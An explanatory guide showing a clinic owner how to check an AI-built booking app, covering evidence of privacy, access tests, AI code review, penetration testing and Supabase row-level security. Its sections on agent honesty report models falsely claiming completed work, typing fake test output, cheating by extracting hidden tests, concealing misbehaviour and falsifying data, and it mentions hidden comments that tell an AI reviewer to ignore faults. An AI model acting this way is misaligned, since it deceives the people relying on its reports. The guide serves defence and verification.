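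A regression test can also keep a mistake in the code. Suppose the owner discovers that the app isn't charging a fee to patients who cancel on Monday evening, and the agent corrects the code. The old test, which expects no fee at 18:00, now fails. If the agent trusts the test, it may change the code back. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) warns that wrong expected results can misdirect a repair in this way. When the owner corrects a rule, she should therefore tell the agent that the old expected results were wrong too, and give it the right ones. If a test fails after some other change, she can ask which case failed and what result the test expected. For a cancellation fee, she can then decide whether the app or the test is wrong.

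## Asking the AI for evidence instead of assurances

If the clinic owner asks her agent whether patient data is private, it will probably say yes and explain why. It could give the same answer even if the app showed every record to every visitor. She learns more by asking for evidence that would look different if the data were not private.

### A ladder of evidence

Some kinds of evidence about an app are easier than others for the model that wrote it to get wrong or make up. The table below ranks them from weakest to strongest. A model's report can be false because the model misunderstood something, or because it is dishonest and reports something its own work contradicts, such as the result of a test it never ran.

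| Evidence | At the clinic | What a mistaken model could get wrong | What a dishonest model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare claim | "Patient records are private." | Anything | Anything |
| A claim with reasons | "They're private because I added a rule that matches each booking to its patient." | Overlook a gap in the rule | Describe a rule that doesn't exist |
| Output that the model pastes | A message in the chat that includes "Access test: 6 passed" | Test the wrong thing, or paste an old result | Type the text without running anything |
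| Output that the platform captures | The platform's own log of the same test | Test the wrong thing, for example from a staff account | Run a program that only prints "6 passed" |
| A check that the owner can repeat | She logs in as one test patient and looks for another's booking | Suggest steps that miss the fault | Make the app behave well only for the test accounts |
| A fact from an observer that the app can't influence | The platform reports that every database table it checked has row-level security | Write a rule that lets in the wrong people | Write a rule that lets everyone in but satisfies the observer |

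The agent's reasons are weak evidence, but they give the owner something to follow up. If the agent explains that a rule matches each booking to its patient, she can ask whether payments have a similar rule.

Command output that an agent pastes into its message can look identical to output the platform captures. The platform writes its own logs, such as the list of steps in Lovable's Details view, so a log can show whether a command ran, but not whether the command tested the right thing.

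An agent could build an app that behaves well only for the test accounts it knows about. This would be similar to what Zhong and colleagues found in their study, where agents often passed tests by violating the specification. The owner can easily guard against this by creating test accounts that she never mentions to the agent.

The ladder ranks evidence by how hard it is to fake or bungle, not by how relevant it is. If the platform confirms that the site has a valid security certificate, that is strong evidence that browsers can connect to it over an encrypted link, but it doesn't show which patients can read which records.

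### How often agents misreport their work

An AI's claim, backed by reasons, might be enough for most purposes if false reports were rare. The most direct recent measurement of how often they occur is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A test called Coding Deception measured how often a model's final message after a coding task was misleading, such as by falsely reporting that the model had completed an action, verified something or still had work running in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In an updated version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported nearly eight times as often as its direct successor, GPT-6 Sol.

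In a simpler test, the models were given a task that would normally need a search, but they had no working search tool. GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to mention the problem.

Neither test resembles ordinary app building. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions its products use to prevent it. OpenAI doesn't expect the rates to match those in real use. The comparison is encouraging about newer models, but the owner can't use it to estimate how many false reports a month of building will produce.

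OpenAI also ran a simulation closer to everyday work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex and had both models redo the last turn of each conversation, with another AI model simulating the tools. An AI monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.62% of the tasks with Astra and 19.46% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor tracks 11 categories of misbehaviour, so only some of these flags are for false reports, although OpenAI gives overclaimed success as a typical low-severity example. Astra's reasoning also showed signs of recognising a test more often (9.6% of tasks against 2.8%), which may have improved its behaviour. The employees who set these tasks work at an AI company, so they would presumably catch some false reports that a clinic owner would believe.

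METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's test suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

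The cheating made GPT-5.6 Sol's ability almost impossible to measure. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. For this model, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

METR's finding about cheating doesn't translate into a rate of false reports to builders, because a clinic app has no hidden answer key to steal. Its conclusion about concealment is more relevant. METR concluded from its own observations and from incidents OpenAI shared that the model tended to conceal misbehaviour, though it didn't measure how often. The trade publication R&D World quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 as acknowledging instances of the model "fabricating research results". OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions.

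METR also warns that if a future model shows much less of this behaviour, it may have learned to avoid detection. This is a reason for some caution about Astra's better scores, although it isn't evidence that Astra avoids detection.

People often respond to a doubtful report by asking the agent if it is sure. A result from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, should discourage relying on the answer. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When a person asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim or withheld a correction. Apollo doesn't regard the low rate as substantial evidence about Astra's honesty, partly because Astra so often showed signs of recognising a test.

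All these figures concern OpenAI's models and may not apply to a builder whose platform uses another company's model. She can reasonably expect most routine reports to be true, but for patient records and payments, where one false report could do serious harm, she needs better evidence than the agent's own report.

### Tools that capture what happened

Programmers have the same problem with their agents. In *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built*, Simon Willison (2026) describes two small tools he wrote to see what an agent's software does while giving the agent as few chances as possible to cheat.

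With Showboat, the agent builds a demonstration document one section at a time. It can add its own notes, but to show a result it has to give Showboat a command. Showboat runs the command and copies the output into the document, so the agent doesn't retype it. Rodney controls a Chrome browser, so the agent can open a page, click a button and save a screenshot for the document.

The agent can still get around this by editing the document directly, since it is an ordinary text file. Willison has seen agents do this, which can leave the document with output that no command produced. According to pkg.go.dev's *showboat* (2026), the tool's documentation page, a user can check a document by running all its commands again and confirming that the outputs still match, though Willison is not entirely convinced by that feature's design. In *Two new Showboat tools* (2026), Willison describes another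 feature, which sends the document piece by piece to a different server as the agent writes it. This copy should make later tampering easier to notice, if the agent can't edit the copy too.

Showboat works well for Willison because he can read a command and judge whether it was a fair test. The clinic owner can't, so a screenshot may be more useful to her. But a screenshot shows one page at one moment, as one user sees it. If it shows a patient's empty appointment list, that could mean that the app hides other people's bookings, or that there were no bookings in the app.

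A recording of the whole session is better because it also shows who logged in and what happened first. Watching a browser test live on Replit gives her much the same information. In either case, she should ask the agent to start at the login page and create a booking that the second patient shouldn't see. The agent still chose the test, though, and the recording can't show how the server would handle a request the agent never made.

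### What Lovable's Trust center confirms

Lovable's Trust center is a public page about a live app, and the agent has no part in producing it. Lovable also produces it without using the app's code, which can't write or edit the results. Lovable visits the app over the network, tests the app's connection and browser settings, and consults its own records, such as the inventory of ready-made packages in the published version. It repeats these checks after every publish and at regular intervals in between.

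When Lovable (2026) launched the page in August, it announced that every newly published public app would have one. The current documentation describes the page as off by default, so the owner has to switch it on in the publishing settings.

Each line on the page carries one of three badges. "Checked" means Lovable ran a test on the live app or its published version and the app passed. "Recorded by Lovable" means the fact comes from the platform's records. "Enabled" means only that a feature, such as automatic security fixes, is switched on.

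The page lists only the checks the app passed, so if one is missing, a reader can't tell whether the app failed it or Lovable never ran it. The owner can compare her page with the full list of checks in Lovable's documentation and ask about the missing ones.

Two of the possible lines concern patient records, and both are easy to read too much into. One means that row-level security is turned on for every database table Lovable checked, but the rules themselves might still allow any logged-in patient to read everything. The other means that a review of the database's access rules finished for the published version, not that the review found no problems. For ready-made packages, however, Lovable has separate lines to confirm that it looked for known vulnerabilities and that it found none.

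The Trust center offers evidence that is very hard for the model that wrote the app to fake, but most of it doesn't address what the owner was asking. Lovable says the page is neither a certification nor an audit, and warns that it doesn't fully assess the app's own code and logic.

The owner should also not confuse the Trust center with a "Security" page inside her app. The agent may have written that page, and anyone who can edit the project can change it.

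### Testing whether patient data is private

An AI asked "Is patient data private?" is likely to say yes. The owner can instead run three tests, each with a definite expected result. She first creates two invented patients, Anna and Ben, using two of her own email addresses. As Anna, she books an appointment and types an odd phrase in the notes, such as "purple kayak". If that phrase later appears on a screen where neither Anna nor a staff member has logged in, the app has leaked a record.

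| Test | What happens | Expected result | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two accounts | The owner logs in as Ben, looks through every page he can reach, then opens the web address of Anna's booking | Anna's slot is unavailable, with no name or note. Her booking page gives a refusal or "not found" | Requests that bypass the app's screens |
| Logged-out browser | Without logging in, she opens the addresses of Anna's booking, the staff calendar and any document Anna uploaded | A login page or a refusal every time | Whether the browser received data that it didn't display |
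| Direct request | The agent or a technical helper, logged in as Ben, asks the server or database for Anna's booking without using the app's screens | A refusal or an empty answer | Other records, and other ways of reaching this one |

She should run the two-account test in two different browsers. Tabs in the same browser often share a login, so she might think she was looking at Ben's account when she was still logged in as Anna. She should also check that Ben can't change Anna's data. If the app gives him any way to cancel Anna's appointment, she can try it as Ben, then log in as Anna and see whether the booking is still there.

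She can run the logged-out test in a private browsing window, as long as she hasn't already logged in from another private window. Uploaded documents need a separate check, because an app can protect its pages and still leave its file storage open. She should also watch each page as it loads. If Anna's details appear briefly before the login page, the app has failed, because the browser has already received them.

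The direct request matters most, because an attacker doesn't have to use the app's screens. It tests whether users can view or change data that isn't theirs, a fault Lovable lists among its scan findings. Lovable's own platform apparently had a similar fault. The OECD's *Lovable AI App Builder Exposes Sensitive User Data via API Flaw* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, describes broken access checks that exposed chat histories, source code and customer records from thousands of projects. Lovable denied a data breach.

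An empty answer to Ben's request could also mean that the agent used the wrong booking number or that Ben's login had failed. The owner can rule out both explanations by asking for three requests in the same form and seeing the raw answers:

1. Anna asks for Anna's booking, and the answer contains "purple kayak".
2. Ben asks for Ben's booking, and gets it.
3. Ben asks for Anna's booking, and gets nothing.

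The first request shows that the booking number is right, and the second shows that Ben's login works. The third proves little unless both succeed. She should also ask the agent to confirm that it used the two patients' ordinary logins. An administrator's key may ignore the access rules, and Ben would then get Anna's booking in the test, which would be a false alarm.

A purple kayak on Ben's screen proves that the app leaks records, but a passed test covers only what she tried. The result can also go out of date, so she should repeat the tests after any change to logins or the database. She should run them on both the production and development copies, because the two may have different settings. This is safe because her patients are invented, and she should never use a real patient's record.

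Other vague questions can become tests in the same way. She can test "Do reminder emails work?" by booking an appointment for the day after tomorrow and seeing whether the reminder arrives. Asking the agent to send her a reminder would be a weaker test, because the agent might send that email itself while the app's automatic reminders stayed broken. She can test "Are bookings saved?" by making a booking on her phone and looking for it the next morning on the clinic's computer.

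### When the owner cannot judge the evidence

One could object that evidence doesn't help someone who can't judge it, and may even make her overconfident. A log full of green ticks looks convincing even when the checks are irrelevant to her question. An owner who has watched a recording, read a log and opened a Trust center page might trust her app more than an owner who has only the agent's word, even if both apps have the same fault.

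This risk is real, but the objection goes too far, because nobody needs to read code to see Anna's note on Ben's screen. As with the cancellation fee, the owner knows beforehand what the right result is. She can also limit the overconfidence by recording exactly what she tested, such as "Ben couldn't open Anna's booking on 7 October", since that test doesn't establish that patient data is private.

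The direct request is harder for her, but she can still look for "purple kayak" in text she otherwise doesn't understand. The two control requests rule out the most likely innocent mistakes. She still has to trust that the answers are real, unless the platform captured them or a helper sent the requests.

She can judge whether one request failed, but not whether every such request would fail. For that, she would need a complete list of the ways into her patients' records, and she can't tell whether a list from the agent is complete. In the app where Deng and colleagues found an access check on the new server functions but not on 11 older ones, a test that sent a direct request to one of the new functions would have passed. Finding the 11 without the check takes someone, or something, that can read the code.

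## Review by a second AI

An AI reviewer is a model asked to find faults in the code or the running app. It may be the same model that wrote the code. It can read all of the clinic app's code in minutes.

A builder can get an AI review by asking the model that wrote the code to check it in the same chat, having a fresh session or a different model read it, or having an AI attack the running app.

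### Checking in the same chat or a fresh one

The simplest method is to add "review your changes" to a prompt. Deng and colleagues tried this in their replay of 70 past mistakes. The old flaw came back in 23.8% of runs with the request and 25.7% without it. The difference is four runs out of 210, which could easily be chance.

A model that reviews code in the same chat where it wrote it may repeat its earlier misunderstandings, as it may when it writes summaries and tests there. A new session removes the earlier conversation, and a different model may also have learned different habits.

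In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) compared these options. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. AI reviewers then looked for the errors.

| Reviewer | Planted errors it found | Share of its findings that matched a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Same model, same session, second pass | 22.7% | 21.0% |
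| Same model, fresh session | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from another company | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.4, a large model from another company | 39.8% | 27.5% |

The fresh session made little difference, and the second pass in the same session did worse. GPT-5.4 found the most errors, but when Song also counted false alarms, its score was not significantly better than the fresh session's. On code alone, the fresh session found 36.7% of the errors, and 46.9% of the problems it reported matched one of those errors.

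The very high false alarm rates are probably overestimates. Song counted a finding as false if it matched no planted error, even if it described a real fault. Software did the matching and may have misjudged some findings. The material was also in Korean, and most of it wasn't code.

Blain and Noiseux (2026) found a much higher detection rate in *Broken by Default*. They asked five models to review the security of code the models themselves had written, using 89 samples that each had a mathematically proven vulnerability. The models identified 70 samples as vulnerable (78.7%), with rates ranging from 67% for GPT-4o to 100% for Mistral Large. Because every sample was vulnerable, the test could not measure false alarms, and a model that flagged all code would have scored 100%. The models are also old now, and the samples, each written in response to a single request, were much simpler than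 a clinic's app.

According to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), AI reviewers often conclude that correct code fails its requirements, and more elaborate prompts can make this worse. So a long, expert-looking prompt from the internet won't necessarily give the owner a better review.

### Reviewers built into Lovable and Replit

Lovable's Deep scan reads all of an app's code. Its progress messages, such as "Reading through your code" and "Double-checking what we found", suggest that an AI model does the work, though Lovable doesn't name one in its description of the scan. The scan is free, and Lovable says it usually takes 3 to 13 minutes.

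It looks for problems such as users who can see or change other people's data, server functions anyone can trigger, and prices a customer can alter. This covers much of the clinic owner's worries about records and payments. Because it is a security review, she shouldn't expect it to notice that the cancellation fee starts at the wrong hour.

The owner normally has to start the Deep scan herself, because only the Quick scan, a faster set of fixed checks, runs every time she publishes. Each finding includes a plain-language explanation, the technical evidence and a severity label. If the scan finds nothing, the page shows "No issues found". Lovable explains that this means only that the last scan didn't surface any. For apps that handle sensitive data, as the clinic's does, the company recommends considering a professional review as well.

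Replit's Security Agent combines an AI model with conventional scanning tools. It works in five steps:

1. It maps the app's routes, which are the addresses that accept requests, and follows how data moves between them.
2. It builds a threat model, an account of what an attacker might want and how they could try to get it.
3. It runs Semgrep, which searches code for risky patterns, and HoundDog.ai, which looks for personal data leaking into places such as logs.
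4. It judges the results in the context of this particular app.
5. It writes a report that gives each finding a severity.

The fourth step matters because pattern-matching tools raise many false alarms. For example, a tool might flag a risky command that no patient can reach. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested AI models as filters for such alarms in an industrial setting, and the best method classified 93–94% of them correctly. But a filter can't find bugs that the scanning tools missed. Replit's agent also analyses the app itself, so it may find some of those.

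Replit has evidence for this design from its January test of the AI scans in two competing app builders. *Why AI Can't Audit Its Own Code, and What Should* (Sowers, 2026) reports that the scans gave different answers on the same code and never flagged a package with a known vulnerability. Neither source is neutral, because Replit was testing its rivals and Sowers works for a company that sells security tools.

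Replit's scan takes up to 15 minutes and reads only the source code. The company warns that the scan isn't a complete security review, and that larger projects can reveal further problems once the worst ones are fixed.

### When two reviewers miss the same fault

If one reviewer misses a fault, a second may catch it. How much the second one helps depends on whether the two tend to miss the same faults. Suppose the first reviewer misses a share p1 of all faults and the second misses p2. The share that both miss is:

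p1 × p2 + r × √(p1 × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p2))

Here r is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses. It is 0 if they miss faults independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same faults.

If each reviewer misses 20% of faults and r is 0, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If r is 0.5, the second part of the formula adds 0.5 × 0.16, or 8 percentage points, so both miss 12%. The second reviewer then reduces the share of missed faults by 8 points instead of 16, so the correlation halves the benefit.

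Song's figures allow a rough estimate of r. In one pair of reviews, the fresh session of the same model missed 94 of the 150 planted errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and 65 of these were the same errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common, so r is about 0.31. Any two reviewers' misses are likely to be somewhat correlated, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

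Together, these two reviews found 56.7% of the errors, while two fresh-session reviews by the same model found 42.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the advantage may have come partly from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, not only from using a different model.

Models from different companies also share more mistakes than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As AI improves, each reviewer may therefore get better, but a second one may be less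 independent. The study used quiz questions and older models, so the 60% can't be used as r for code review.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models weaker than themselves, sometimes by a lot if the same company had made both. This can happen without favoritism, because a grader that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as correct. An AI reviewer that shares the generating model's mistaken idea of a safe login would likewise approve an unsafe one.

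*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for replacing human code review with AI, but accepts that a model family may overlook the kind of vulnerability it tends to write. It recommends several AI reviewers, potentially based on different models, and specialised ones for security. It also warns that text hidden in the code, such as a comment, could instruct a reviewer to ignore a fault. An innocent comment might also mislead a reviewer, for example by claiming that another part of the app had already checked the patient's identity.

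The owner may still gain something from a review by a different company's model. Lovable can sync a project to an online code repository, where another coding agent could read it. But agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviewers.

### What AI reviewers found in 200 live apps

In their security study, Deng and colleagues also ran a large trial of AI reviewers on apps like the clinic's. They started with 74,800 public GitHub projects that contained traces of Claude Code or Lovable. They removed very small and very large projects, tutorials and others unlikely to be in real use. They then kept only those that AI had started and in which AI had made at least 90% of the changes and written at least 90% of the code. This left 9,041 apps, of which 984 were live web apps. They drew their 200 at random from those 984.

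Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GitHub Copilot, running GPT-5.3-Codex, each audited every app twice, following a different set of security instructions each time. The audits produced 11,150 reports in total, many of them duplicates. Merging the duplicates and removing flaws that AI hadn't introduced left 2,125 possible flaws.

Another AI agent then checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw and tried to build a harmless attack on the live app. It kept 1,287 flaws. Finally, two researchers examined each one separately and accepted 1,186.

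The checking agent rejected about 44% of the possible flaws, though some of those may have been real. Human reviewers rejected only 8% of the flaws that passed its check. This suggests that if a builder gets a list of problems from an AI that has only read the code, many will be false alarms, and that trying the attacks removes most of them.

The researchers rated 780 of the confirmed flaws critical or high. Adding up their figures by type gives:

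- 268 cases of broken access control
- 147 cases of injection, in which the app treats text from a visitor as instructions
- 125 failures to check properly who someone is
- 88 failures of encryption or of keeping secrets
- 152 others

The audit seems to have missed little. On Juice Shop, a practice app with a list of known security flaws, it found 95.7% of them. The models may have seen some of those flaws in training, though others were disclosed later. Two security researchers reviewed 20 of the real apps without seeing the AI's reports, and found nothing that it had missed. With only 20 apps, the true miss rate could be as high as 15%, and flaws that both the AI and the researchers missed wouldn't be counted.

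These results combine four audits, but the clinic owner would probably run only one. The researchers added a second agent because Claude Code was reviewing apps that it had also written.

### Letting an AI attack the running app

A penetration test is an authorised attack on an app to find its security weaknesses. Lovable offers one through the security company Aikido, whose AI agents send harmful input, probe the login and try to gain permissions that an ordinary user shouldn't have. They also read the source code, which helps them spot faults in the app's logic.

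When Lovable announced the service in March, each test cost $100 and took one to four hours. *Lovable partners with Aikido to offer affordable pentesting for builders* (Moyal, 2026) put the price of a traditional test by a security firm at $5,000 to $50,000. Moyal works for Lovable, and the claim that the AI test offers the same depth comes from the seller. The price may have changed since June.

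The owner has to give the agents a test account, or they can attack only what a logged-out visitor can reach. Aikido's *Integrate your Lovable Apps* calls this the most important part of the setup. One account is the minimum, but she should provide two patient accounts, such as Anna's and Ben's from her own tests, so the agents can try to reach one patient's bookings from the other's account. Before the test, Lovable makes her acknowledge a warning about changes to the database. She would be wise to run the test on a copy with no real patients but the same access rules as the live app.

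Replit offers a similar attack on the app's preview, along with a review of the code. According to Replit's *Black-box pen tests*, if an app uses the login service Clerk, the test runs once as a logged-out visitor and once as a test user. It creates a second test user only when it needs to check whether one account can reach another's data.

A working attack is stronger evidence of a flaw than an argument that an attack should work. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to argue against each finding, all agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a serious flaw. One practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist. The paper also reports that the software project curl closed its reward scheme for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

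Someone who can't read code can also judge a demonstration more easily. Aikido's findings include steps to reproduce an attack, so the owner or a helper can follow them and see whether Anna's "purple kayak" note appears in Ben's account.

A successful attack proves that there is a security flaw, but finding no attack is much weaker evidence of safety. A few hours of failed attempts cover only the attacks that the agents thought of, from the accounts they had. A clean result can also mean that the test login didn't work. Lovable says that every finding from Aikido is confirmed, but gives no figure for how many flaws the test misses.

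The owner can roughly test what a reviewer would notice by planting a fault. In a separate copy of the project that contains only invented patients, she asks the agent to let every logged-in patient read all bookings, then runs the Deep scan. If the scan doesn't report the problem, its clean result on the real app is very weak evidence that patients' data is private. If it does, she knows it can catch at least this version of the fault.

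### Deciding what to fix

The owner still has to decide which findings to accept. Lovable lets her ignore one if she gives a reason, such as "This is intended" or "This is wrong". If a scan finds that anyone can see which appointment times are free, she can dismiss the warning as long as no names are visible. If it finds that anyone can call the function that marks bookings as paid, she can't tell whether this is a security flaw or how the payment company reports a payment. She can ask the reviewer what an outsider could do with the function and how to demonstrate that on a test booking.

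Severity labels help someone who can't read the code only a little in telling correct findings from false alarms. In Song's experiment, the reviewers from other companies marked 70.0% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false alarms. Accepting every finding is also risky, because each unnecessary repair could break something that worked.

Even when the reviewer is independent, the model that wrote the code usually makes the repairs. "Try to fix" in Lovable sends the finding to the project chat, and Replit divides accepted findings into tasks that its Agent can work on in parallel. An agent can make a warning disappear by removing the feature or hiding the problem, so the owner of a clinic's booking app, for example, should check that patients can still book and pay.

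Both platforms recommend running the scan again after a repair, but AI reviews vary, so a finding can disappear even if the error remains. In Song's experiment, three sets of fresh-session reviews by the same model found 56, 37 and 29 of the same 150 errors. Repeating the specific attack is a better check, and Aikido has a "Retest issue" option for this. For a leak between patients, the owner can also log in as Ben again and look for Anna's booking.

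## Database access rules and their default settings

An AI reviewer might miss that one user can read another user's booking, but a database with the right access rule refuses that request every time, even if the user writes it by hand instead of using the app. In many AI-built apps, the browser sends its requests straight to the database, so such a rule is the only thing that keeps strangers out of the records.

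### Why the browser queries the database directly

In a traditional web app, the browser asks the server for a patient's bookings, and server code checks who is asking before it fetches them. Supabase, a company that hosts databases, makes much of that server code unnecessary, so an agent has less to build. It generates a Data API, which lets a web page read and change database tables through ordinary web requests. Supabase provides the database behind many of the million projects that people create on Lovable every week. UpGuard found that Claude Code recommends Supabase more often than any other database, according to Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*.

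The patient's browser needs the public key to send these requests. Supabase designed this key to be visible to anyone who looks in the code that the site sends to every visitor. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz compares the key to a project identifier and says it is safe to expose if the database has proper row-level security (RLS), but gives full access if there is none. Asking her agent to hide the public key would not help the clinic owner, because the browser still has to send it. Supabase also issues a secret key that bypasses RLS and belongs only in server code.

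The database assigns each request a role based on whether the sender has logged in. Without a login, the role is `anon`. After a login, the browser also sends proof of who the patient is, and the role is `authenticated`. Grants control whether the role can access the table at all, and RLS controls which rows the user may read or change. Supabase's *Securing your API* advises using both on everything the Data API exposes.

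### One appointments table in four states

Suppose the clinic's appointments table has one row for each booking, and a column called `patient_id` records whose booking it is. Until 2026, Supabase's default settings gave every new table a grant like this one:

```sql
grant select, insert, update, delete
  on public.appointments to anon, authenticated;
```

The four verbs mean read, add, change and delete. With this grant and no RLS, anyone who has the public key can do all four to every booking.

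Turning on RLS without writing any rules hides every row, so the booking pages go blank. An agent can fill them again with a rule, which the database calls a policy:

```sql
alter table public.appointments enable row level security;
create policy "read appointments" on public.appointments
  for select using (true);
```

The condition after `using` decides which rows the user gets. Here it is always true, so RLS is on and everyone can still read everything. An owner-only rule replaces that condition with a comparison:

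```sql
drop policy "read appointments" on public.appointments;
create policy "patients read their own" on public.appointments
  for select to authenticated using (auth.uid() = patient_id);
```

`auth.uid()` is the ID of the account that sent the request, so a row passes only if it belongs to that account. Finally, the agent can take the grant away:

```sql
revoke all on public.appointments from anon, authenticated;
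```

Now the database refuses every request from a browser before it even looks at the row rules.

| State of the table | A stranger gets | Anna gets | Ben gets | Anna's "My appointments" page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant, no RLS | Every booking, with the power to change or delete it | The same | The same | Looks right |
| RLS with a rule that admits everyone | Every booking, to read | The same | The same | Looks right |
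| RLS with an owner-only rule | An empty answer | Her own bookings | His own bookings | Looks right |
| No grant | A refusal | A refusal | A refusal | Shows an error or nothing |

The page looks right in three of the four states because its code requests only Anna's bookings. A stranger can send the same request without that limit. So the owner can't tell from using the app whether the table is private or public, although she would notice the missing grant within a minute.

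Two small variations are easy to miss. If the agent writes `to authenticated using (true)`, strangers can't read any bookings, but every logged-in patient can read all of them. The owner's logged-out test would pass, and only a direct request from Ben's account would reveal the problem. The agent could also leave out the `drop policy` line. Postgres, the database software that Supabase uses, normally shows a row if any one rule allows it. Adding the owner-only rule without removing the old one would therefore change nothing, though the agent could truthfully report that it had added the rule.

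### What an owner-only rule leaves unsolved

The clinic's reception staff need to see all bookings, which the owner-only rule doesn't allow, so the app needs a second rule that gives staff access. If the app records who is staff in a profile that users can edit, a patient could send a request that marks her as staff too.

The public calendar has to show visitors who haven't logged in which times are free, but RLS works on whole rows. A visitor who may read the row for Tuesday at 15:00 can also see the patient's name and note if they are in that row. To get the calendar working, an agent might let everyone read the appointments table. A safer design puts the available times in a separate table with no names in it.

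The risk to payments is less obvious. Suppose patients may change their own bookings, and each booking has a column called `paid`. A row rule that lets Anna change her booking lets her change every column the grant covers, so she could mark it as paid by sending a request herself. She could also avoid the late fee by moving the appointment to next week and then cancelling it. The rule would allow both. To prevent this, the agent can limit the grant to harmless columns and leave payments and cancellations to server code that checks them.

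RLS also doesn't apply to database functions, small programs stored in the database that a browser may be able to call. Some run with their creator's permissions instead of the visitor's. One of these could return everyone's bookings even if the rules on the appointments table were correct, which is why Supabase advises developers to review them carefully.

An owner could avoid direct database access by having the app send everything through server code and switching off Supabase's Data API. Requests to that API would then fail, whatever the grants and rules are. The server code would have to check permissions instead, and most of the broken access control that Deng and colleagues found was in server code.

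### The Lovable flaw and the dispute about responsibility

The problem became widely known in 2025 through apps built with Lovable. Tangermann's *Companies Are Discovering a Grim Problem With "Vibe Coding"* describes a report from that March by Matt Palmer, who worked at Lovable's competitor Replit. Palmer found the same access flaw in 170 of 1,645 Lovable apps, or about 10%. On one site, which turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages, he and his colleagues found the email addresses of roughly 500 users.

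Palmer's employer had an interest in the result, but another engineer also found open apps. In April, he posted that he had got into several sites on Lovable's own recommendation page, according to Semafor's *The hottest new vibe coding startup Lovable is a sitting duck*. In 47 minutes, he had found home addresses, personal debt amounts and keys to other services.

Lovable responded by adding a security scan that runs before an app is published. According to Palmer, the scan checked only whether a row rule existed, not whether the rule was correct. The appointments table with `using (true)` would have passed.

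In May 2025, the flaw entered the CVE list, a public catalogue of known security flaws, as CVE-2025-48757. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) describes an insufficient RLS policy in Lovable up to 15 April 2025 that let attackers read or write to the generated sites' database tables without logging in. The entry is labelled "Disputed" because Lovable objected that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data.

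Lovable has a point, since only the clinic can decide that appointments are private and opening hours are public. But its objection is about who is to blame, not whether strangers could read the data. Lovable also leaves the access rules to people who may never have heard of RLS, even though its own agent usually writes them.

An access rule can also do the opposite of what was intended. TechRadar's *Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps exposing thousands of users* reports that in 2026 the security researcher Taimur Khan found 16 vulnerabilities in an education app that Lovable had showcased. The main one was an access check that blocked logged-in users and let everyone else in. It exposed more than 18,000 user records and let strangers delete accounts and change credit balances. Lovable replied that every project includes a free security scan before publishing, and that developers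 decide whether to follow its recommendations.

### How Moltbook's database was open

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, went viral in early 2026. Its founder announced that he hadn't written any of its code. Wiz's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found the public key within minutes. They used it to request a few agents' names and login tokens, which work like passwords, directly from the database. The database returned the tokens. With RLS in place, it should have returned an empty list or an error.

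Anyone could have done the same with 1.5 million login tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some conversations contained keys to other services, so the damage could have spread beyond Moltbook. Visitors could also edit any post on the site, and Wiz tested this by changing one.

The repair took four rounds. Wiz reported the problem shortly after 22:00 UTC on 31 January. Moltbook had secured three tables by 23:29 and four more by 00:13, but 18 minutes later Wiz found that strangers could still change posts. Once Moltbook had blocked that, Wiz found three more open tables, one of which held 29,631 email addresses from people who had signed up for a future product. The last fix came at 01:00.

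Moltbook had help from security researchers and still needed several attempts to secure its database. So if the clinic owner finds that Ben can read Anna's booking, repairing the appointments table is only a start. She should ask for a list of every table with its grants and row rules. The list should come from the database itself, because an agent writing it from memory may leave out a table.

### How many databases strangers can read

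In September 2026, UpGuard published the results of a much larger search. Its researchers used a website-analysis service and a Google dataset to collect about 300,000 web domains that appeared to use Supabase, then tried to read a table called "users" on each one. They found 16,326 databases with readable tables. More than half contained signs of personal data, and a smaller share held passwords or login tokens.

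The cases that UpGuard looked at more closely were serious:

- A valet parking service in the United States exposed data on more than 100,000 customers, including licence plates and staff notes about them.
- A Canadian immigration service had nearly 5,000 user records open, with 884 passwords stored as plain text.
- An African government's consulate in France exposed 25,000 people's records, including which emergency housing they were living in.

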